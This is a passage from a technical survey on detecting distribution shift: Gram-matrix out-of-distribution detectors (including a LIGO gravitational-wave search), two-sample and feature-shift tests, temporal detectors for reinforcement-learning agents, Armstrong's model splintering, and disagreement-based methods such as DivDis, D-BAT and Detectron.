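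Row sums can hide a changed pairing too. Suppose channels A and B respond together in training, as do C and D. In a new environment, A responds with C and B with D, each as strongly as before. Every row loses one large entry and gains another of the same size, so all four sums stay the same. Sastry and Oore measured a small loss from using row sums, but they tested on ordinary OOD datasets, which differ from the training data in many ways at once.

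### A search for unknown gravitational waves

Marianer, Poznanski and Prochaska (2020), in *A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources*, used the method to look for new kinds of gravitational-wave sources. The usual searches compare data from the two LIGO gravitational-wave detectors in the United States with predicted signals, so they could miss a source that nobody has modelled.

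Marianer and colleagues trained a network on 20 classes of spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Most of the classes were types of instrument noise called glitches. To save computing time, they used only first-order Gram matrices from 26 layers. They processed about two million seconds of data from each LIGO detector, roughly 13% of the time when both detectors had data in the first two observing runs.

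They set the threshold to flag few enough spectrograms for people to look at every one. The method flagged 378 out of about two million, or 0.02%. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would have flagged about 100,000. Of the 378, 176 showed known kinds of glitches and 122 showed no visible pattern. Another 25 contained loud artificial signals that LIGO had injected to test its equipment. The remaining 55 had unusual patterns, but each appeared in only one detector, so they were unlikely to have come from space. The search found no candidate for a new source.

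A search that finds nothing is informative only if it could have detected a real signal, so Marianer and colleagues added simulated signals to the data. The Gram method flagged more than half of the signals in three families of long signals with rising frequencies. A second detector, which looked for low density in a two-dimensional map of the network's late features, missed all three families. It had also missed all 25 of LIGO's artificial signals, which suggests that the Gram matrices preserved information that the late features or the map had lost.

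Both methods missed the short bursts, many of which resembled glitches from the training set. They also missed most simulated supernovae, even at 0.2 kiloparsecs (about 650 light years), which is very close by astronomical standards. The null result therefore provides little evidence about most of the signals physicists expect.

### Medical data and later variants

Later work has adapted the method to other data and networks. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) rescales the Gram entries for skin images to between 0 and 1, so that all the minimums and maximums are on the same scale. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) applies Gram statistics to YOLOv10, a network that locates objects in images. It uses them as a baseline, alongside Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ViM, to test whether a general OOD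 score can detect degraded pictures.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested three detectors on models for skin images, lung sounds and the movements of people with Parkinson's disease. The table gives the detectors' FPR95.

| Model and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, tested on faces | 0.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
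| Skin lesions, tested on another lesion dataset | 89.9% | 74.1% | 85.7% |
| Lung sounds, tested on YouTube audio | 2.0% | 3.5% | 91.9% |
| Lung sounds, tested on another stethoscope dataset | 54.4% | 58.2% | 92.7% |
| Parkinson's, tested on healthy people imitating patients | 2.0% | 1.0% | 30.0% |

The Gram method again did well on plainly different inputs and badly on similar ones, except for the imitated tremors, which it detected almost perfectly. The most worrying result came from the stethoscope test. The lung-sound model's accuracy fell from 78.5% on its own test data to 2.1% on the other recordings, yet the detector accepted more than half of those recordings as familiar.

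That makes the detector nearly useless for checking a single recording. But it still flagged about 42% of the new recordings, compared with 5% of familiar ones, so someone who counted the flagged recordings in a batch would soon notice the change.

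## How can a stream of data show that the environment has changed?

The Gram detector for lung sounds flagged about 42% of recordings from an unfamiliar dataset and 5% of familiar ones. Suppose a clinic runs it on batches of 20 recordings and raises an alarm when it flags at least four in a batch. If the flags are independent of each other, the clinic would raise an alarm for 1.6% of batches when nothing has changed and 99% when the recordings come from the unfamiliar dataset.

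This is a simple statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the new data come from the same distribution as the old data. The false-alarm rate, here 1.6%, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Power, here 99%, is the probability of rejecting it when the distribution has changed in a particular way. Power usually grows with the number of samples, but only if the test measures something that the change affects.

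### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test compares two sets of data directly. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within two sets with similarity between them, needs a threshold before it can serve as a test. A permutation test provides one:

1. Calculate MMD² for the old and new data.
2. Pool the data, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and calculate MMD² again.
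3. Repeat this many times, and raise an alarm if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the original split is no different from a random one, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

The similarity function k determines which changes the test can detect. In the bird pictures, the share of matching backgrounds falls from 90% to 10%. If k is 1 when two pictures show the same kind of bird and the same background, and 0 otherwise, the average similarity is 0.41 within each environment and 0.09 between them, so MMD² is 0.41 + 0.41 − 2 · 0.09 = 0.64. If k instead gives half a point for the same kind of bird and half a point for the same background, all the averages are 0.5 and MMD² is zero. The commonly used Gaussian kernel multiplies the similarities of the separate features, so it can detect the change in how birds and backgrounds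 are paired.

Another method trains a classifier to distinguish old data from new. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) trains it on half of each set and tests it on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess, and would get more than 60 of 100 held-out inputs right less than 2% of the time. In the bird example, the best possible classifier labels every mismatched picture as new and is right 90% of the time.

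Counting correct answers discards the classifier's confidence. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the probabilities themselves. If c(x) is the probability that x is new, and both sets are the same size, then

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = q(x) / p(x)

where p is the old density and q the new one. The classifier's odds therefore estimate the likelihood ratio, which the most powerful test would use if both densities were known.

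An option that needs less computation is to run old and new data through a model already in use and compare its outputs. The typicality test for batches does this with a density model's likelihoods, and other tests count disagreements between classifiers. Rabanser and colleagues compare an ordinary classifier's probabilities, one class at a time, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

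Such a test can miss a shift that severely reduces the model's accuracy. In the bird example, a classifier that relies only on the background predicts "waterbird" for half the pictures in both environments. Its predictions have the same distribution before and after the change, even though most of them are now wrong.

### How many samples it takes

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They simulated ten kinds of shift, such as added noise, rotated images and missing examples of one class, and altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the data. The tests had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

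| Data compared | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, one class at a time | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Output of an untrained compression network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
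| Classifier trained to distinguish old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier trained to distinguish old data from new did badly on small samples, probably because half the data went into training it. Testing a classifier's probabilities worked best overall, but it missed about a fifth of the shifts even with 10,000 samples, and the type of shift affected detection as much as the method did.

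| Shift, using the classifier's probabilities | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Missing examples of one class | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Small rotations, movements and zooms | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Strong noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Only one class left, some images altered | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

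A shift that affects few inputs is also harder to detect. With 100 samples, the detection rate was 64% when the shift altered all the data and 25% when it altered a tenth of it.

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing features one at a time did about as well as testing them jointly. The result is weak evidence about detecting broken correlations, because they didn't design any of the ten shifts to preserve the distribution of each feature.

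### Sample sizes for a broken correlation

For a single pair of features, we can calculate how many samples a test needs. Fisher's z-transformation turns a correlation r into

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If the features are roughly Gaussian and the n samples are independent, the estimated z is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. Suppose the training set is so large that we know the old correlation exactly. A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power then needs

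n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / (z_old − z_new))²

The cutoff for a 5% false-alarm rate is 1.96, and 80% power requires an extra margin of 0.84, for a total of 2.80. A correlation of 0.9 has a z of 1.472 and a correlation of 0.5 has a z of 0.549, a difference of 0.923. So n is 3 + (2.80 / 0.923)², or about 13.

| Correlation falls from 0.9 to | Gap in z | Samples, one pair tested | Samples, 300 pairs tested |
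|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.923 | 13 | 28 |
| 0.7 | 0.605 | 25 | 61 |
| 0.8 | 0.374 | 60 | 155 |
| 0.85 | 0.216 | about 170 | about 460 |

Detecting a large change in a correlation takes 13 new samples, while a small change takes more than ten times as many. If the old correlation was estimated from a sample only as large as the new one, detecting the large change takes about 22 new samples.

Testing each feature separately doesn't help if the individual distributions stay the same. Each test's null hypothesis is still true, so the test rejects it 5% of the time, whether it uses 13 samples or a million.

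The last column shows how much harder it is to detect a change without knowing which correlation will break. With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so 25 features have 300. If each pair has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 will raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 300 ≈ 0.00017 per pair. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but stronger evidence is then needed to raise an alarm for any pair.

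### Finding the feature that changed

Testing pairs of features doesn't directly identify which feature is responsible for a change. In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) test whether each feature's distribution given all the others has changed, so 25 features need only 25 tests. They imagine an attacker who replaces one sensor's readings with a recording from an earlier day. The recorded readings have the right distribution but no longer move with those of nearby sensors.

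For feature j, the null hypothesis is that p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) is the same in the old and new data, where x₋ⱼ means all the other features. The fastest version of the test fits one density to the old data and another to the new data, then compares their slopes:

γⱼ = average of (∂ log p(x)/∂xⱼ − ∂ log q(x)/∂xⱼ)²

The joint density p(x) equals p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) · p(x₋ⱼ), and p(x₋ⱼ) doesn't depend on xⱼ. The derivative of log p(x) with respect to xⱼ therefore equals that of log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ), so a single gradient calculation gives this derivative for every feature.

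For two standardised Gaussian features with correlation ρ, the slope along x₁ is −(x₁ − ρx₂) / (1 − ρ²). At the point (2, −2), the slope is −20 if ρ is 0.9 and −2 if ρ is 0. If a sensor's readings stop following those of its neighbour, the slopes differ greatly and γⱼ is large. But with only two features, both conditional distributions change, so the test can't identify which sensor is at fault. With more sensors, Kulinski and colleagues choose the one with the largest γⱼ.

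The simulation had 25 sensors, one of which was attacked in half the trials. A detection counted only if the method identified the right sensor. Dependence is measured as the mutual information between the attacked sensor and all the others. The table also gives the equivalent correlation between the sensor and its best prediction from the others, assuming the mutual information was calculated with natural logarithms. Precision is the share of reported attacks that were correct, and recall is the share of attacks found.

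| Mutual information | Equivalent correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 93% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 92% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 61% | 13% |

Tests of each sensor alone had a recall of 0% at every strength, as expected from how the attack works. The conditional test requires the sensors to be related, and it fails if an attacker controls enough of them to keep their readings consistent.

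In a second experiment, now with three sensors under attack, Kulinski and colleagues tested a stream after every 50 new samples, using a sliding window of the most recent data. When all 25 sensors depended directly on each other, the test detected 63% of attacked windows at a window size of 200 samples and all of them at 1,000, though with more false alarms. The larger window also raised the recall for identifying the attacked sensors from 21% to 76%. Across all the networks and window sizes, the average delay before an alarm was at most about 170 samples.

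Kulinski and colleagues also used real data (household energy use, gas-sensor readings and COVID-19 deaths), and again simulated attacks in half the trials. Because the data drifted naturally, the test with the ordinary threshold raised an alarm in every trial, including those without an attack. The researchers then set the threshold from stretches of clean data so that it allowed for normal change over time.

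| Data | Recall, ordinary threshold | Recall, threshold allows for drift | The same with time order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 100% | 9% | 96% |
| Gas sensors | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 100% | 0% | 83% |

When the test allowed for drift, it missed nearly all the attacks. Shuffling the data in time removes the drift but keeps the relationships between features, and on the shuffled data the test detected the attacks again. So the attacks were detectable in principle, but ordinary drift hid them.

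### Correlation over time

The batch tests above ignore the order of observations, so they can't detect a change in how each observation depends on earlier ones. This is a problem for reinforcement learning agents, which learn to choose actions by trial and error and so receive their data as a sequence. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of dust on a robot's camera, which causes a run of related errors instead of random ones.

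They model this with autoregressive noise:

Yₜ = φ · Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is fresh random noise and φ is the share of the previous value that carries over. At the start of an episode φ is 0, so the noise values are unrelated. At a random moment the experimenters introduce a correlation without changing the size of the noise. Each reading still has the same distribution as before, but it is now correlated with earlier readings. This resembles the change in the bird pictures, except that the two features are the same measurement at different times.

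A detector that scores one observation at a time can't detect that noise has become correlated over time. Predicting the next observation doesn't necessarily help. PEDM, an ensemble of neural networks, predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as its score. If the noise was unpredictable in training, the best the model could learn was to predict its average, so the errors stay the same size when the noise becomes correlated. In a test where the observation was pure noise, PEDM had an AUROC of 51% when each value depended on the previous one and 50% when it depended on the value two steps earlier.

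### DEXTER and DEEDEE

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, looks at the last ten observations together.

1. It treats each dimension of the state, such as the angle of a pole, as a separate series.
2. It calculates 794 features of each series, including its minimum, its frequencies and its correlation with earlier values.
3. An isolation forest for each dimension scores the features. The forest splits the training data at random values, and an unusual point ends up on its own after only a few splits.
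4. It averages the scores over all dimensions.

On the pure-noise test, DEXTER had an AUROC of 89% for one-step correlation and 83% for two-step correlation.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced the 794 features with two. One is the mean of the ten values in a window. The other measures how similar the last value is to the other nine:

similarity = s · exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x_last − xᵢ)²

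The constants s and σ control its sensitivity. The rest of the design is the same. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

The table gives AUROC at the medium noise level for two simulated tasks. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Reacher it moves a jointed arm to a target. The noise affects either what the agent observes or the actual state of the system.

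| Task and noise | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, observations, one-step | 60% | 89% | 96% |
| Cartpole, observations, two-step | 51% | 90% | 89% |
| Reacher, observations, one-step | 84% | 91% | 87% |
| Reacher, observations, two-step | 51% | 63% | 80% |
| Cartpole, state, one-step | 63% | 88% | 87% |
| Cartpole, state, two-step | 61% | 80% | 78% |
| Reacher, state, one-step | 55% | 51% | 87% |
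| Reacher, state, two-step | 55% | 70% | 87% |

DEEDEE's clearest gains were on Reacher. Across all three noise levels, it beat DEXTER in ten of the twelve tests with noise in the state. Aljaafari and colleagues also claim seven wins out of twelve for noise in the observations, but their table shows six wins and a tie. DEEDEE was often slightly worse on changes that don't involve correlated noise, such as a different body mass.

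Aljaafari and colleagues don't explain why two features that don't measure correlation can detect it. A possible explanation is that temporal correlation changes the distribution of both features, which an isolation forest can detect. If ten noise values are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their mean has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single value. If φ is 0.95 and the spread of single values stays the same, they hardly cancel, and the figure is 0.92. The same change reduces the expected value of d from 18 times the noise variance to about 4 times.

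DEXTER and DEEDEE analyse each dimension separately, so neither would detect a change in which two dimensions stopped moving together but each kept its usual pattern over time. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test noise correlated across dimensions.

### Repeated tests and delay

A monitor that tests a stream again and again will eventually raise a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at a 5% rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Nasvytis and colleagues control this with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

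Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

A change in the environment can be detected by keeping a running sum of Aₜ − Ā, where Aₜ is the current anomaly score and Ā is the average score on familiar data. The sum stays small while scores vary around the average and climbs when they stay above it. If scores rise by 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 1, the alarm goes off after about ten steps. The threshold is set so that about 1% of familiar episodes trigger an alarm, counted per episode rather than per step.

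On pure noise, DEXTER with CUSUM took an average of 20 steps to detect one-step correlation and 28 to detect two-step correlation. PEDM with CUSUM didn't detect either within the 200-step limit. But PEDM was faster at detecting severe, sudden changes. When Nasvytis and colleagues strongly disturbed the actions, forces or body mass in Cartpole, PEDM raised an alarm within about 3 steps on average, while DEXTER took at least 50. They suggest combining the two methods, which seems sensible because a large error in a single step is strong evidence on its own.

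### Harmless changes and late alarms

With enough data, a test can detect changes that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, where the handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. They also split photographs of objects by viewing angle, using one half of the rotation as old data and the other as new. The test correctly reported a shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't drop.

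One way to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones is to take the inputs that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, have someone label them, and check the model's accuracy on them. This requires far fewer labels than labelling the whole sample would.

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured how much detection helps with safety. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and move a box, then changed the task in five ways, such as making the box heavier or replacing it with a sphere. Three detectors, including PEDM, distinguished changed episodes from normal ones with an average AUROC of about 90%.

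They then checked whether each alarm came early enough to stop the arm and prevent a dangerous drop. On average, the detectors caught only 52% to 65% of the preventable drops in time. Their false-positive rates were 81% to 85% because they also raised alarms in many episodes with no drop to prevent. The heavy box was especially difficult. All 30 of its drops were preventable, but the best detector raised the alarm in time for only 43% of them.

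## Can disagreement between once-correlated features serve as an alarm?

A statistical test on a stream of data can show that a correlation has changed, but not whether the change affects the answers a model should give. An alternative is to keep several rules that fit the training data equally well and raise an alarm when their answers differ.

In an example from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a factory sorts two kinds of object. Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped and furred, while rubes are red, cube-shaped and smooth. Colour, shape and texture always agree in the training data, so a sorting machine could use any one of them, or a majority of the three, and make no mistakes.

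Three two-valued features have eight combinations, and training covers only two. A rule can assign either label to each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the training data perfectly. The table shows four of them.

| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, smooth cube (training) | rube | rube | rube | rube |
| Blue, furred egg (training) | blegg | blegg | blegg | blegg |
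| Red, furred cube (new) | rube | rube | blegg | rube |
| Red, furred egg (new) | rube | blegg | blegg | blegg |

The texture rule classifies the red, furred cube differently from the other rules. The colour and shape rules agree on the cube, so telling them apart takes an object like the red egg. All of the rules reproduce the training labels, so we can't use those labels to tell which rule is right.

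### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. In the podcast interview *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he defines it as what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal or a reward function break down. A reward function gives each situation a number, which an AI system tries to maximize. One of his examples is the ether, the medium that physicists once believed carried light. They abandoned the ether but kept some of the physics that had referred to it.

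Armstrong describes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features. E is a set of environments, the situations in which the model is meant to apply, each described by its features. Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, the AI creates and updates its own features, and people assign only one of them, the reward.

A refinement is a new model that covers every situation the old one did and is better in some way, such as accuracy. For example, the van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law, which treats all gases alike. It adds the volume of the molecules as a feature, so it treats nitrogen and oxygen differently. A litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure is one situation in the old model but several in the new one.

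Suppose the old reward function counts red objects, and the refined model adds texture, shape and whether an object stays dark at night (bleggs glow). Many reward functions on the new features match the old one wherever the old model applied. Armstrong calls these refactorings. Any weights that add up to 1 will do:

R(x) = α · red + β · smooth + γ · cube + δ · dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1

Each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if not, so every ordinary rube scores 1 and every blegg scores 0. Weights of −1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would give the same scores, even though they penalise redness. While the old correlations hold, this rule works even if the system sees only an object's colour, because Q lets it infer the other features. But a red object that is otherwise like a blegg scores −1.

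Adding features does no harm as long as they keep agreeing. The reward function splinters when several natural refactorings give clearly different values in situations the new model allows.

### A feature discovered after training

Armstrong claims that looking for such splits can detect new conditions, even through a feature that nobody noticed during training. Suppose the system later learns that rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium. The metal always matched the colour in the training data, but in the new environment many rubes contain vanadium. "Count the red objects" and "count the palladium objects" both extend the old reward function, but they now give different counts.

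The comparison has to start from the training environment. If the system extends its colour rule to the new environment before learning about shape, it has already committed to colour and detects no ambiguity. It needs to add shape first and then recheck the training data, where the labels fit both colour and shape.

For this to work, the system must represent the feature and know its values in training. A sorting machine with a black-and-white camera can't detect that an egg is red. If nobody opened the training objects, learning about palladium doesn't reveal whether the metal matched the colour in them.

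### Which rules count as natural?

Without some restriction on the rules, every new object would set off the alarm. For example, a rule could count all red objects except one particular object that will arrive tomorrow. It would fit the training data perfectly but disagree with the colour rule about that object, even if the object is an ordinary rube.

Armstrong therefore compares only natural refactorings, roughly those that can be defined simply in terms of the features. He admits that this definition is full of vague terms and suggests measuring degrees of naturalness. Simplicity also depends on the features chosen, since a rule that is simple in terms of temperature can be complicated in terms of the deviation from a standard temperature. Le Lan and Dinh found the same weakness in density-based detectors, whose ranking of inputs depends on the choice of coordinates.

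A harder problem is the number of harmless combinations. Twenty two-valued features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the features always agreed in training, 1,048,574 of these are unseen, and each has at least one feature that points to a rube and at least one that points to a blegg. If a rule based on any single feature counts as natural, the alarm will go off for all of them, making it no more selective than a detector that flags every unseen combination.

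Suppose that in a new factory, each of an object's 20 features independently has a 1% chance of being wrong for that kind of object. Then 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of objects would trigger an alarm, and most of them would have only one odd feature, such as a bald patch on a blegg.

The system could ignore objects on which 19 of the 20 features agree, but the remaining feature may be the one that matters. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that learns to drive people to the airport by copying experts. In its examples the passengers always survived and the car was always yellow, so the AI has no basis in the data for treating survival as more important than the car's color.

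### Letting chosen features vary

One of Armstrong's proposals is to penalise situations that were improbable in training, using log Q(e) for a situation e. A strict version would penalise the system for acting at a later date than any in its training data. He therefore suggests that people list features that may vary freely, such as time, or that may decorrelate from each other. For example, they could let digestion decorrelate from brain activity for a medical AI that was trained on healthy people but whose task concerned only the brain.

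This reduces the number of unseen combinations. If 15 of the 20 features can vary freely, the other five have 32 combinations, 30 of them unseen. But Armstrong warns that each additional freedom allows new errors, and whoever writes the list must already know which changes are harmless. The method seems best suited to environments that people partly understand in advance.

### New conditions without a new model

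One commenter objected that Armstrong's proposal merges two different events, going out of distribution and refining a model. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, and then receives a picture of a white cat. The classifier is now out of distribution, but it has the same features and probabilities as before, so it hasn't refined its model.

Armstrong replied that what works for one event may work for the other. The commenter agreed that the responses might be much the same once trouble has started, but argued that prevention differs because a new environment requires monitoring the surroundings, while a refined model requires changing the learning system.

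The objection seems right for detection. Most neural networks keep a fixed set of inputs and a fixed structure after training, so an alarm that depends on the model refining itself might never go off. Someone has to construct the competing rules deliberately. Several methods do this by training models to agree on the old data and disagree on the new data.

### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction from shared internal features. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data, unlabelled data from the new environment and a few labels for the new data. The loss is

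Σᵢ (classification loss of head i) + λ₁ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The first term uses the training data, and the other two use the unlabelled data. I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The last term keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix p(y), so that a head can't give every new input the same label.

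Rewarding disagreement directly would not be enough, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another on new inputs disagrees completely but still uses the same feature. The mutual information between the two heads is then as high as possible, so the loss penalises it.

In the second stage, a person labels the new inputs on which the heads differ most, usually 16, and keeps the head that gets the most right. In the factory, an inspector would label the red, furred cubes.

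Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched training pictures, so r is 1 and the background predicts the label perfectly. The table gives the method's accuracy with two heads or two networks on the worst of the four pairings of bird and background.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen with new labels | 36.0% |
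| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing the better of two ordinary networks barely helped, presumably because both had learned the background. That supports the earlier worry about ensembles whose members share a spurious correlation. DivDis, using four new labels, also did better than two methods that retrained a network with 128 labels.

In another test, each input combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. When the pairing became random and the photograph determined the label, earlier methods did no better than chance, while DivDis exceeded 75%. A single well-chosen label was enough to identify the right head. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, DivDis detected tumours at a new hospital with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data.

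DivDis did worse on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. When the experimenters tuned every method on worst-group accuracy, DivDis reached 55.0% on that measure and the best competitor reached 81.1%. When they tuned on average accuracy instead, DivDis's worst-group accuracy stayed at 55.0% and the same competitor's fell to 40.6%.

Lee and colleagues used disagreement to choose a classifier, but it could also work as an alarm. In the bird pictures, a head that used the bird and one that used the background would disagree on 10% of training pictures, where r is 0.9, and on 90% of pictures from the environment where r is 0.1. A test of either head's predictions alone would not detect the change.

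### D-BAT

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains whole networks one after another. The first learns in the usual way. The second minimises

(classification loss on training data) + α · (agreement with the first network on unlabelled OOD data)

For two classes, the agreement on one input is

A = −log[p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the chance of getting two different labels if each network picks one at random using its own probabilities. If both networks are 90% sure that an object is a rube, that chance is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second is 90% sure that it's a blegg, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty only 0.20.

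Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this method finds the other feature in a simple case where colour and shape both match the label perfectly in training and the first network uses only colour. If the unlabelled data contain objects whose colour and shape disagree, the best second network uses only shape.

The result doesn't extend directly to three features. The rule that disagrees most with colour on all six unseen combinations is "go by colour if all three features agree, and otherwise do the opposite". It uses shape and texture only to recognise that an object is new. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this as a general weakness of the method, which fails to produce varied features when telling the old data from the new is easier than learning those features.

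The choice of unlabelled data therefore matters a lot. The table compares the better of two D-BAT networks with a network trained in the ordinary way. In the second pair of columns, the unlabelled data come from a different distribution than the test data, for example other kinds of object or another hospital.

| Test | Ordinary | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | Ordinary | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
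|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matched the label in training | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Clothing joined to a matching digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck joined to a matching digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |
| Household items in a new style | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |

The two results for ordinary training on coloured digits differ because the second test has only five digits, which makes guessing easier. For cars and trucks, most of the gain disappeared when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Results for the household items hardly improved, perhaps because no single shortcut dominated their training data.

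Pagliardini and colleagues also tested whether the disagreement shows up as uncertainty. They trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as disagreement data, and tested the ensembles on CIFAR-100 images. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, while most D-BAT probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on familiar images, at 91.2% compared with 92%. But CIFAR-100 images have the same format as the disagreement data, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of novelty.

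### Detectron

Detectron uses disagreement between classifiers to test a batch of data for harmful covariate shift. Given a classifier f already in use, it measures how easily another classifier can agree with f on old data while disagreeing with it on new data (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*).

1. Train a new classifier g on the labelled training data P, and also train it to avoid f's answers on the unlabelled batch Q.
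2. Remove the inputs on which g disagrees with f. Train another classifier to disagree on the rest, and continue for up to five classifiers.
3. Record φ, the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed with f.
4. Do the same with 100 batches of held-out familiar data, and raise an alarm if φ for the new batch is higher than in 95% of them.

The training loss, apart from a constant factor, is

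Σ_P (classification loss of g) + λ · Σ_Q (disagreement loss of g)

For N classes, the disagreement loss is the average of −log g_c(x) over the N − 1 classes that f didn't predict. It is lowest when g gives no probability to the class f predicted and divides it equally among the others. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of inputs in the batch. For a batch of 50, λ is 1/51, so disagreeing on the entire batch counts for slightly less than classifying one more training example correctly.

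Step 4 is essential because a large network can eventually memorise exceptions and disagree about anything. With enough training, φ approached 1 on familiar batches as well as new ones, so the test could no longer tell them apart. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early.

They also prove that if g's disagreements with f are more frequent on new data than on old data with high enough probability, the distribution must have shifted. For n unseen inputs from each source, the bound is

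½ · (1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 this is about 41%. The theorem requires inputs that g wasn't trained on, though, and splitting a batch of ten would leave very few. Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs it trains on, so its false-alarm rate depends on the comparison with familiar batches instead of on the theorem.

The experiments used three real shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set made in nearly the same way as the original CIFAR-10 test set, Camelyon17 again involves a change of hospital, and the heart-disease data are patient records from different health systems. The table shows the share of shifted batches detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The entropy version compares how uncertain the combined classifiers are, and the last column shows the best result from seven other methods for each row.

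| Data | Batch size | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

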